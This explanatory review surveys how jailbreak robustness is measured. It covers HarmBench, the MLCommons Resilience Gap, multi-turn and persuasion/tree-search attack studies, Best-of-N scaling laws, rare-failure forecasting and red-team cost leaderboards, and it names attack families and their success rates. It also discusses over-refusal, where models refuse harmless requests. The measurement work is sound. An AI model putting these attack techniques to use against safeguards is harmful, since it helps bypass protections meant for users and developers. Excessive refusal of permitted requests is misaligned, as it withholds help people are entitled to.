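Researchers who compare models usually fix the goals, the techniques and the judge, and change only the model. In the most informative version, called a paired design, they give each model every goal, first plainly and then with each technique. Analysts can then subtract the harmful answers that the model would have given without an attack. Using the same mix of easy and hard goals for every technique also rules out the reversal that can occur when attackers choose their own goals.

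### From HarmBench to private test sets

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) made this kind of comparison standard. Earlier papers on new techniques often used their own goals and judges. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) describes HarmBench as perhaps the most widely adopted red-teaming framework, with 510 harmful behaviours and 33 models. Mazeika and colleagues found that no technique worked well against every model, and that every model was vulnerable to at least one technique. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, but robustness differed considerably between families, which suggested that training mattered more than size.

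The name *HarmBench* now also refers to a different test. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes data from a Stanford leaderboard that sends 400 harmful requests to 81 models in plain form, whereas the original test wrapped the requests in 16 attack methods. The leaderboard also uses a different classifier as judge. Its figures are therefore baseline rates and are not comparable with the original attack success rates. The lab lists this plain version as saturated, meaning that it has limited ability left to distinguish between the best models.

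No single benchmark has replaced HarmBench. Several newer teams keep their attacks secret because developers can train models on public prompts. For each of 54 models, for example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a private attack seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds in one attempt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead ranks four models by how much it costs to break them. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, also withholds its attacks, but it has a paired design and provides enough detail for readers to check much of the arithmetic.

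### The Resilience Gap

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, chosen from the most downloaded chat models on one hosting service, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. The "Accessible" class, for models of up to 31 billion parameters, contains Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The "Large" class contains DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. They gave each model the 264 goals plainly and in versions disguised with twelve techniques. They left one technique out of the results because of a limitation in the judge.

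The main measure is the Resilience Gap, which is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. Over all models and goals, 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of attacks drew an unsafe response, so

Resilience Gap = (100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points

Both rates are per attempt, with one response to each prompt, so using eleven techniques doesn't inflate the attack rate as it would a best-of-11 rate. But an average over techniques can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model answers 10% of plain requests harmfully. Nine techniques confuse it and succeed 2% of the time, while the other two succeed 35% of the time. Its average under attack is 8%, so its Resilience Gap is −2 points, even though an attacker who uses either of the two stronger techniques succeeds 3.5 times as often as one who simply asks.

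The 7.57-point average also combines two very different groups of models. The three Accessible models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five Large models averaged about −0.5. On average, then, the attacks gained nothing against the Large models.

Maple and colleagues treat the difference between the classes as preliminary because they tested so few models. The classes also differ in more than size, since only Google has a model in both and its two models come from different generations. Qwen 2.5 7B was at a particular disadvantage because the team had used it to choose the attack settings and to generate the prompts for one technique, and they acknowledge that its gap may be too high. Scale Labs tried to avoid this problem in an earlier dataset, for which red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting a specific model.

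### Techniques and hazards

Role-play and template attacks had the highest average rate of unsafe responses, at 35.7%. Attacks that place the request inside a wrapper or a structured format came next, at 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct commands to override the rules and two categories of small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, at most four points above the baseline.

In Niloy and Rahaman's study, by contrast, obfuscation succeeded on 62% of prompts, but the study used different models, different goals and a different judge. Neither figure applies to encoding attacks in general.

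Maple and colleagues suggest that encoding may score low because some models cannot decode the request and so respond harmlessly. If so, encoding could become more effective as models become more capable, unless safety training also covers encoded requests.

The results by hazard look more varied than they are:

| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe when asked plainly | Unsafe under attack |
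|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
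| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The rates under attack all lie within eight points of each other, so the gap depends mostly on the baseline. Maple and colleagues attribute this to attacks having more refusals to overcome where models refuse most often. That is plausible, but the baselines are also imprecise. Each comes from 192 responses (24 goals on eight models), and the one for violent crimes is based on three unsafe responses.

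The way the team chose its goals adds to the doubt. Maple and colleagues tested about 12,000 candidate prompts on twelve models and kept those that drew unsafe responses from at least two of the twelve, or 17%. Among these, they preferred prompts that most models handled safely, and two reviewers then picked 24 for each hazard. Yet the eight benchmark models responded unsafely to the violent-crime goals only 1.56% of the time. Either these eight models are much safer on this subject than the original twelve, or many of the original "unsafe" labels were mistakes.

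The selection also kept only goals that at least two models had answered harmfully, so the Resilience Gap might be larger or smaller for harmful requests in general.

### How far the judge can be trusted

All nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but lower on the two scores behind that verdict: 0.54 for acceptance of the harm and 0.63 for practical help. Compared with the full set of human labels, the automated judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

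Those error rates cannot apply to the benchmark results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and an even larger share of unsafe ones, would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but this judge flagged only 11.08% of the responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of the responses to attacks. Using those error rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a true baseline rate of −59%, which is impossible. The mismatch probably arose because the labelled responses, which all came from attacks, included a much larger share of difficult cases than the benchmark did. To correct the published rates, the team would need human labels for a sample of the benchmark's own responses.

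MLCommons tries to reduce the effect of judge errors by grading each model relative to a reference model. A model with less than half the reference's rate of unsafe responses gets "Very Good", and one with at least three times the rate gets "Poor". This works if the errors multiply every rate by the same factor, but false alarms mostly add to each rate. Suppose the reference model's true rate is 2% and another model's is 6%, so the second model should get "Poor". If the judge also flags 5% of safe responses, the measured rates are about 7% and 11%. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.6, and the second model gets "Fair".

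### Three models that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked plainly. Judge errors could not cause this if their rates were the same in both conditions, because they would multiply the true gap by TPR − FPR, which shrinks it without changing its sign. Either the judge's error rates differ between plain and attacked responses, or something other than judge error explains the negative gaps.

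Maple and colleagues offer three explanations but say that their results cannot distinguish between them. Chance could also explain a small gap in either direction, such as the 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B, because a baseline of 11% measured on 264 goals has a margin of error of about 3.8 points.

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the technique and refuses whatever the prompt contains | Put harmless requests through the same techniques and count refusals |
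| The model doesn't understand the disguised request | Disguise harmless questions in the same way and count wrong or irrelevant answers |
| The judge misses harmful content in unusual formats | Have people label plain and attacked responses from these three models |
| Chance, or mistakes in choosing the goals | Repeat the plain requests, then run both conditions on new goals |

One experiment with disguised harmless requests would test the first two explanations. Misunderstanding seems the less likely, because the smaller models should have more trouble decoding a request, and they had the largest gaps. If the models are reacting to the technique itself, they may be safer against familiar attacks but less useful to someone with an innocent reason to send a role-play or encoded text. Maple and colleagues expect more developers to train models this way and may test for it separately in future.

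### Why the earlier gap of 19.8 points is no starting point

Version 0.5 of the benchmark, from October 2025, introduced the paired design and reported a Resilience Gap of 19.8 points for text models. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from the two versions that vulnerability fell by more than half in a year, because the models, goals, attacks and judge all changed.

The mix of models could explain the entire fall. The Accessible models in v1.0 had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure, and the Large models bring the average down. The team had aimed for five models in each class, but two selected models became unavailable on the hosting service, leaving only three Accessible ones. With five in each class and the same class averages, the overall gap would have been about 10 points instead of 7.57.

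To measure a change between versions, MLCommons would have to run some of the v0.5 models through v1.0, or the new models through the old test. Comparing the two scores for each of those models would show how much of the difference comes from the test itself.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

The MLCommons benchmark uses only single prompts, but attackers can send follow-up prompts. Conley and Chang compared single-prompt attacks with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

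Each of the 15 models received 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. For eight models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

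| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Nova Lite | 43% to 65% | 8% to 30% | −34.74 |

The ranges for Nova Lite, an Amazon model, follow from its change of −34.74 points and the lowest and highest rates in the study. Throughout those ranges, Nova Lite is much more vulnerable than Gemini 3 Pro to single prompts and much less vulnerable in conversation.

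That reversal is too large to be chance. If the attacks were spread evenly, each model faced about 466 of them in 97 conversations. Attacks in the same conversation are probably related, but even if each conversation counts as a single observation, the margin of error is at most about 10 points per model. Another reversal is much less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate on single prompts, while Nova 2 Lite had the lowest in conversation, at 7.89%. Their 3.3-point gap in conversation is within the margin of error even if all the attacks were independent.

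Conley and Chang call their evaluation paired, but it pairs two tests of the same model rather than individual requests. The multi-turn test had about 97 conversations and the single-turn test had 2,006 prompts, so the requests cannot match one for one, and the change in the success rate may reflect different requests as well as the extra turns. Specialised advice and profanity were among the content types on which single prompts succeeded most often. MLCommons left specialised advice out of its benchmark because its standard allows full answers as long as the model adds a disclaimer. A model that gives advice freely could therefore score badly on Cisco's single prompts and still resist more serious requests in conversation. This might help explain why all three Amazon models did better in the multi-turn test.

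The comparison also includes xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its reasoning mode, which makes the model work through a problem before answering. The multi-turn success rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on, and Conley and Chang changed nothing else in the test. Results from one model don't establish that reasoning generally improves safety, but a published rate for Grok 4.1 Fast is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which mode was tested.

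### Persuasion and search on three Anthropic models

The same technique can also affect closely related models very differently. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. He heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which developed the attack software and describes the study as independent of Anthropic.

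The study used 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. It tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 against four families of attack, but Fable 5.1 against only two, PAP and TAP. PAP rewrites the request once using persuasion, with no feedback from the target. TAP is a tree search in which an attacking model tries several prompts, keeps the promising ones and revises them for up to three rounds. The study ran both techniques on every goal against all three models, which gives a matched subset of 15,652 attempts per model.

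| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% (235) | 0.42% (33) | 7.63% (597) |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% (667) | 5.02% (393) | 8.75% (685) |
| Matched subset | 5.76% (902) | 2.72% (426) | 8.19% (1,282) |

This is a technique-by-model interaction, which the *δ* term in a regression captures. Tree search succeeded about 12 times as often as persuasion on Fable 5, nearly three times as often on Opus 4.8, and only 1.15 times as often on Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 would therefore look almost equally vulnerable in a benchmark that used only tree search, but Fable 5.1 would look two and a half times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in one that used only persuasion.

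The rates are comparable between models (across a row) but less comparable between techniques (down a column), because a whole tree search counts as one attempt, while a persuasion attempt is a single prompt. The study's total success counts, 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 1,282 for Fable 5.1, are not comparable because Opus 4.8 faced twice as many families of attack. About 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, produced only 80 of Opus 4.8's successes.

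Fable 5.1 joined the study months after the others, and Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on it, so a better attacker could account for some of its higher success rate. He argues that a stronger attacker should help both techniques about equally, whereas the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was far greater for persuasion. But persuasion depends on getting one prompt right, while a tree search can recover from a weak start, so better writing might well help persuasion more. He also notes that tree search on child-safety goals succeeded less often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 (5.49% against 10.17%), which a stronger attacker would not explain. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but he hasn't done so.

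The interaction doesn't depend on the later round. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacking model. Opus 4.8 was 1.7 times as vulnerable as Fable 5 to tree search but seven times as vulnerable to persuasion.

A first scorer flagged apparent successes, and five models from different companies judged only those. A response counted as a success only if at least four of them agreed that it was one. Under this rule, Fable 5.1 is the most vulnerable of the three tested models, but Opus 4.8 would be if one or two votes were enough. Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold. The rates leave out any successes that the first scorer missed.

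Franco also found that Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of the matched attacks, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. When only those responses are counted, the success rates for tree search are closer together (10.13% for Opus 4.8, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1), but those for persuasion still differ widely (3.07%, 0.69% and 9.50%, in the same order). He concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to respond.

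The models still aren't directly comparable after this adjustment, because each answered a different set of prompts and Fable 5 may have left the most dangerous ones blank. Comparing only the goals that all three answered would be fairer. For anyone who only wants to prevent harm, an empty response also counts as a successful defence, but it becomes a problem if the model leaves harmless requests blank too.

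### Counting harmless requests that models refuse

Franco's goals were all harmful, so his results cannot show whether Fable 5 would also refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Some benchmarks therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes one that mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts that resemble them.

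Scale Labs' *Fortress* contains more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Scale Labs ranks models by a risk score and shows an over-refusal score beside it, so readers can see when a model has achieved safety by refusing too much.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the two instead. The company, which publishes comparisons of AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. The index uses versions of four public tests, including Fortress, and a new test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. It measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers. The score is a weighted mean of the two shares, with more weight on refusing harmful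 requests.

The choice of weights can decide the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 88% and answers 95%. B ranks higher, 90 to 85, if refusals count twice as much as answers, but A ranks higher, 94 to 89, if they count nine times as much. A hospital that answers patients' questions about overdoses and a company that runs a children's game would reasonably choose different weights, so they need the two rates separately.

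Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, and closed models through their developers' services. It does this to imitate a motivated attacker, who can download an open model and leave out the filters. The scores are therefore useful for judging misuse, but a company that deploys an open model behind a filter could find it safer than its score suggests.

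The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with weapons. It leaves out areas like bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It draws on a list of risks from NVIDIA and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Both companies develop AI models, so they have a stake in which risks are included, although the harms in this first version are hard to dispute.

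### What a ranking over known attacks can establish

A fixed set of attacks gives better evidence of weakness than of strength. If role-play makes a model give harmful answers to a third of the goals, and people have checked a sample of those answers, the model has a weakness that anyone can exploit with a published method. A low success rate means only that these attacks, with these settings, seldom worked. A determined attacker can succeed at least as often as the best attack in the set, and may succeed far more often.

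Keeping a fixed set of prompts secret only partly prevents it from going out of date. The MLCommons benchmark takes its techniques from published papers and other known sources, and its goals from a public set, so a developer can train a model to resist those kinds of attack without seeing the test.

Fixed tests are most useful for close comparisons. A developer can run the same attacks on two versions of a model before release to see whether an old weakness has returned. Such a test can catch changes like the difference in how often persuasion works on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, if the attack prompts also stay the same.

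Choosing between models is harder because their ranking depends on the mix of attacks and harms. On Franco's matched subset, attacks with cybersecurity goals succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. For fraud and other economic crime, the rates were about 8.2% on Opus 4.8 and 13.5% on Fable 5.1. A bank worried about scams and a software company worried about malware could therefore reasonably choose different models.

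## How success grows with attempts and cost

Fixed benchmarks usually test an attack once on each goal, but a real attacker can keep trying. Substituting a benchmark's average success rate for *p* in the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, overestimates how often a persistent attacker would succeed, unless every goal is equally hard.

### Same average, different curves

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of single attempts, averaged over all goals. Three invented sets of goals share that average:

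- Equal goals: every goal has a *p* of 0.01.
- Split goals: half the goals never succeed, and the other half have a *p* of 0.02.
- Graded goals: *p* varies smoothly from goal to goal. A few goals are far above 1% and many are close to zero (a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 49.5).

The table gives the share of goals that succeed at least once.

| Attempts per goal | Equal goals | Split goals | Graded goals |
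|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 93% |

With 100 attempts, the attack succeeds on 63% of equal goals but only 43% of split goals. Differences in difficulty always lower the curve, because repeat successes on easy goals raise the average success rate, but each goal counts only once toward the share achieved.

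Split and graded goals have almost identical success rates up to 100 attempts, but finish at 50% and 93%. The difference comes from goals that are very hard but not impossible, which a small test can barely detect. A goal with a *p* of 0.0005 fails 100 times in a row 95% of the time, just as an impossible goal would. A team that wants to predict the effect of more attempts should therefore record the successes and attempts for each goal, and still be wary of predicting far beyond the number of attempts it made.

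### How a power law can appear

For any one goal, the chance that all *K* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*, which shrinks exponentially as *K* grows. If *p* is 0.01, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The share of a set of goals not yet achieved can fall much more slowly, because it averages exponentials that shrink at different rates. After *K* attempts at each goal, nearly all the goals with *p* well above 1/*K* have been achieved and nearly all those with *p* well below 1/*K* have not, so the share remaining is roughly the share of goals with *p* below 1/*K*.

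If that share shrinks as a power of 1/*K*, the pooled curve is a power law:

share of goals unbroken ≈ *C* × *K*^(−*a*)

For example, if *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unbroken share is exactly 1/(*K* + 1), which is 9.1% after 10 attempts, about 1% after 100 and about 0.1% after 1,000. The exponent *a* is 1, so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many goals unbroken. The graded goals in the table have an exponent of 0.5. Their unbroken share falls from 22% to 7% between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, close to the 3.2-fold drop this exponent implies. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend beyond the data.

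### The dispute over the exponent

Several groups have reported power laws for Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request. Biroli (2026) summarises and disputes their results in *Escaping Alignment*. According to Biroli, Hughes and colleagues reported a power law in 2024. Feng and colleagues derived an exact one in 2026 by assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution across goals. Halder and colleagues reported that the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential approach to 100%.

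Biroli tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests. He made 100 altered copies of each request and collected 300 responses to each copy. In a separate run, he made 10,000 altered copies and collected one response to each. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off, whereas a fixed power law would have kept it constant. Of the requests that had not yet succeeded, 79% would still fail after ten times as many attempts if the exponent were 0.1, and 1% if it were 2.

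His explanation is that the logarithm of the success rate roughly follows a bell curve across goals. This distribution has fewer nearly impossible goals than a power law requires, so the share of goals still unbroken falls faster and faster.

Biroli attributes the change to an exponential decline to the list of goals being finite. After enough attempts, only the hardest goal is likely to remain unbroken. The expected unbroken share is then (1 − *p*)^*K* divided by the number of goals, where *p* is the hardest goal's success rate, so it falls exponentially. In his data, the exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100 at this stage. When he repeated the calculation on random subsets of the goals, the change came earlier for smaller subsets, which is good evidence that the length of the list caused the crossover in his experiment. For the crossover that Halder and colleagues reported, he claims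 only that a finite list is consistent with it.

Errors by the main judge, Granite Guardian, make some of these numbers doubtful. For one of the models, people in a blind audit found only 14% of the successes it flagged to be harmful. Granite flagged 4.4% of responses, so about 3.8% of all responses may have been false alarms. If these were spread evenly across the goals, they alone would make 98% of goals appear to succeed within 100 attempts. Biroli repeated the analysis with the stricter HarmBench classifier, whose flags were right 79% of the time. The exponent still rose with the number of attempts, so the case against a fixed power law does not depend on Granite's errors. But with HarmBench, the crossover was predicted at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the 10,000 tested, so he observed it only with Granite's less reliable labels.

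Biroli's fitted values also show how a model can be easier to break on a typical goal but harder to break on every goal. A typical goal succeeded on about 6.4% of attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4.6% on Qwen2.5 3B. But difficulty varied much more between goals on Llama, so a goal two standard deviations harder than typical had a success rate of about 0.15% on Llama and 1.5% on Qwen. With 100 attempts, an attacker would have a 14% chance of achieving that hard goal on Llama and a 79% chance on Qwen. These figures don't rank the two models, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations separately for each.

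### Forecasting more attempts

A forecast depends on an assumption about the goals that no attempt has yet achieved. Biroli compared three such assumptions by fitting each to results from up to 100 altered copies, then predicting the share of goals that would remain unachieved with up to 10,000 copies. The errors below are for two Qwen models and three ways of labelling the responses.

| Assumed pattern | Typical error in the predicted unbroken share |
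|---|---|
| Biroli's model, with roughly log-normal success rates | Factor of 1.05 to 1.23 |
| Beta-distributed success rates | Factor of 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Fixed power law | Factor of 1.4 to 20 |

When fitted to a random half of the requests, the model also predicted the share of the other half that remained unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2 under the stricter labels.

Biroli's forecasts used all 300 responses to each of the 100 copies, or 30,000 responses per goal, three times as many as in the run he was predicting. The test therefore shows that the model can forecast the effect of new alterations, but not that a small test can forecast a larger attack. On the smaller Qwen model, the beta assumption was equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The two forecasts diverged only once the share of unbroken goals fell below one in a thousand, which is less than half a goal on a list of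 400. All three methods assume that every altered copy comes from the same random process, so they do not apply to attacks that adapt to earlier failures.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer preparing to release a model might test it on 1,000 requests, but users will send millions, most of them different from the ones in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the riskiest request in a large deployment from a test that may contain no failures at all.

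They start by estimating each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A request that has produced only refusals can still have a small probability of producing something else. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line:

log(share of requests with a higher score) = *a* × score + *b*

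Extending the line gives the score that only one request in 100,000 would exceed. In effect, the method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four, so the method would predict one in 100 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and one in 10 for the riskiest of 100,000.

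The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. The line holds if the scores have a Gumbel tail and the test is large enough to reach that tail. The test requests must also come from the same population as the real ones. Using the line requires measuring very small probabilities, which Jones and colleagues mostly did by calculating how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful answer, or a key word within it. A developer can do this quickly, but an outsider usually cannot see the model's word probabilities. One specific answer is also only a stand-in for harmful help in general.

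They tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

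The average error was much worse, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted one bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore use these forecasts as a warning that a problem may appear at scale, but a forecast of low risk deserves less trust.

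The riskiest request is not the only concern, because many tiny risks can add up. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk as the chance of at least one harmful response when *n* different requests each get a single response:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance, the aggregate risk is 63%, even though no single request looks dangerous.

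### Attempts until the first success

A red team often stops working on a goal as soon as one attempt succeeds, and gives up when its budget runs out. If it gives up after ten failed attempts, it knows only that the first success would take more than ten, if it came at all. Medical researchers have similar data when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They call those patients' survival times censored, because they know only that death would come later than the last observation.

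Suppose a team tries to achieve ten goals, with up to ten attempts at each. Five succeed, on attempts 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7. Those five took an average of three attempts, but reporting that an attack "takes three attempts" would ignore the five goals that never succeeded. Counting ten attempts for each of those goals, the team used an average of 6.5 attempts per goal. Statisticians call this a restricted mean because it counts attempts only up to a set limit, here ten.

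Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply this approach to attacks on AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. They plot a discovery curve, which gives the share of goals that have succeeded by each attempt, and summarise it by adding up its values:

restricted mean jailbreak discovery = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(*S*)

Here Dis(*s*) is the share of goals achieved by attempt *s*, and *S* is the budget. For the ten goals above, the sum is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.0. It would be 5.0 if the same five goals had all been achieved on the first attempt, and 0.5 if they had all been achieved on the tenth. The success rate after ten attempts is 50% in all three cases.

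Talokar and colleagues estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the success rate at each step among only the goals still under attack. When every unbroken goal gets the full budget, this gives the same answer as counting successes. The method is useful when some runs end early, for example because a provider suspends an account. But it assumes that runs end early for reasons unrelated to how hard the goal is. If a team abandons its least promising goals early, the estimated curve will be too high.

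### What the agent study found

Talokar and colleagues used 44 harmful scenarios, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 test cases. One language model wrote a multi-step attack plan, and another carried it out in a conversation of up to ten turns. If a plan failed, the system tried a new one, up to ten per case, so the time axis is in plans rather than messages. A judge counted a case as a success once the agent had completed every step of a plan. A separate score from 0 to 100 measured how much of the harmful task the agent carried out with its tools.

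| Target | Score, single prompt | Score, up to 5 plans | Score, up to 10 plans | Cases with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

The paper emphasises that its multi-turn system scored more than twice as high as a single prompt on Qwen3-Next. The comparison is uneven, because the single prompt got one try, while the system kept its best result from up to ten plans. Even with the extra attempts, the system scored only five points higher on Gemini 3 Flash.

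The last five plans added between three and five points on every model. Goals of unequal difficulty would produce this kind of slowing. Survival analysts describe it using the hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. For the split goals at the start of this section, the hazard falls from 1% on the first attempt to 0.23% after 100 failures. No goal has become harder, but attacks on the easier goals have mostly succeeded, so most of the remaining goals are impossible. A falling hazard is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to recognise the attacker.

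Talokar and colleagues compared languages using a Cox regression, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the hazard. They compared each scenario only with itself in other languages, so that differences in difficulty between scenarios could not distort the result. Of 18 comparisons with English (six languages on three models), five had 95% intervals that excluded a ratio of 1. About one would do so by chance if language made no difference. Two remain significant after converting the published intervals to *p*-values and applying Holm's correction. Telugu made attacks less likely to succeed on Qwen3-Next (95% interval 0.44 to 0.74), and Urdu made them more likely to succeed on Gemini 3 Flash (1.18 to 2.08). These results support the paper's conclusion that less widely used languages do not consistently weaken agents' guardrails, although earlier studies of chatbots had found that they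 did.

A Cox regression assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same from the first attempt to the last. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) found that this assumption failed in a study of how long nine AI models kept to a correct answer while a user argued against it. Statistical models that let a factor stretch or shorten the time to failure predicted the timing much better, with an error score of about 0.18 compared with 0.34. Red teams that report hazard ratios should check the same assumption, although the study measured changed answers rather than bypassed guardrails.

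### Putting a price on the first success

The agent study counts a plan as one attempt whether it succeeds in two turns or ten, though the longer plan takes more effort. An analyst can instead measure the time axis in hours or money. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, and Davies writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models.

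The research non-profit FAR.AI measures the cost of attacks in dollars. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, it collected 67 building blocks for attacks, such as personas, encodings and fixed follow-up messages, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It then assembled 1,000 attacks at random and had one experienced red-teamer design another 500. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

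Each of these areas has 72 goals, half of them technical requests without a stated motive and half openly harmful requests. FAR.AI first tried every attack on eight goals per area. If an attack succeeded on at least four of the eight, FAR.AI tested it on 24 new goals, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on all 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen about 97% of the time, so apart from errors by the judge, the screening should have discarded few universal jailbreaks.

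| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, random attacks | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 0 of 1,000 |
| Universal, expert-guided attacks | 385 of 500 (77%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 0 of 500 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 |
| Headline cost | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 |
| Modelled cost by area | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 |

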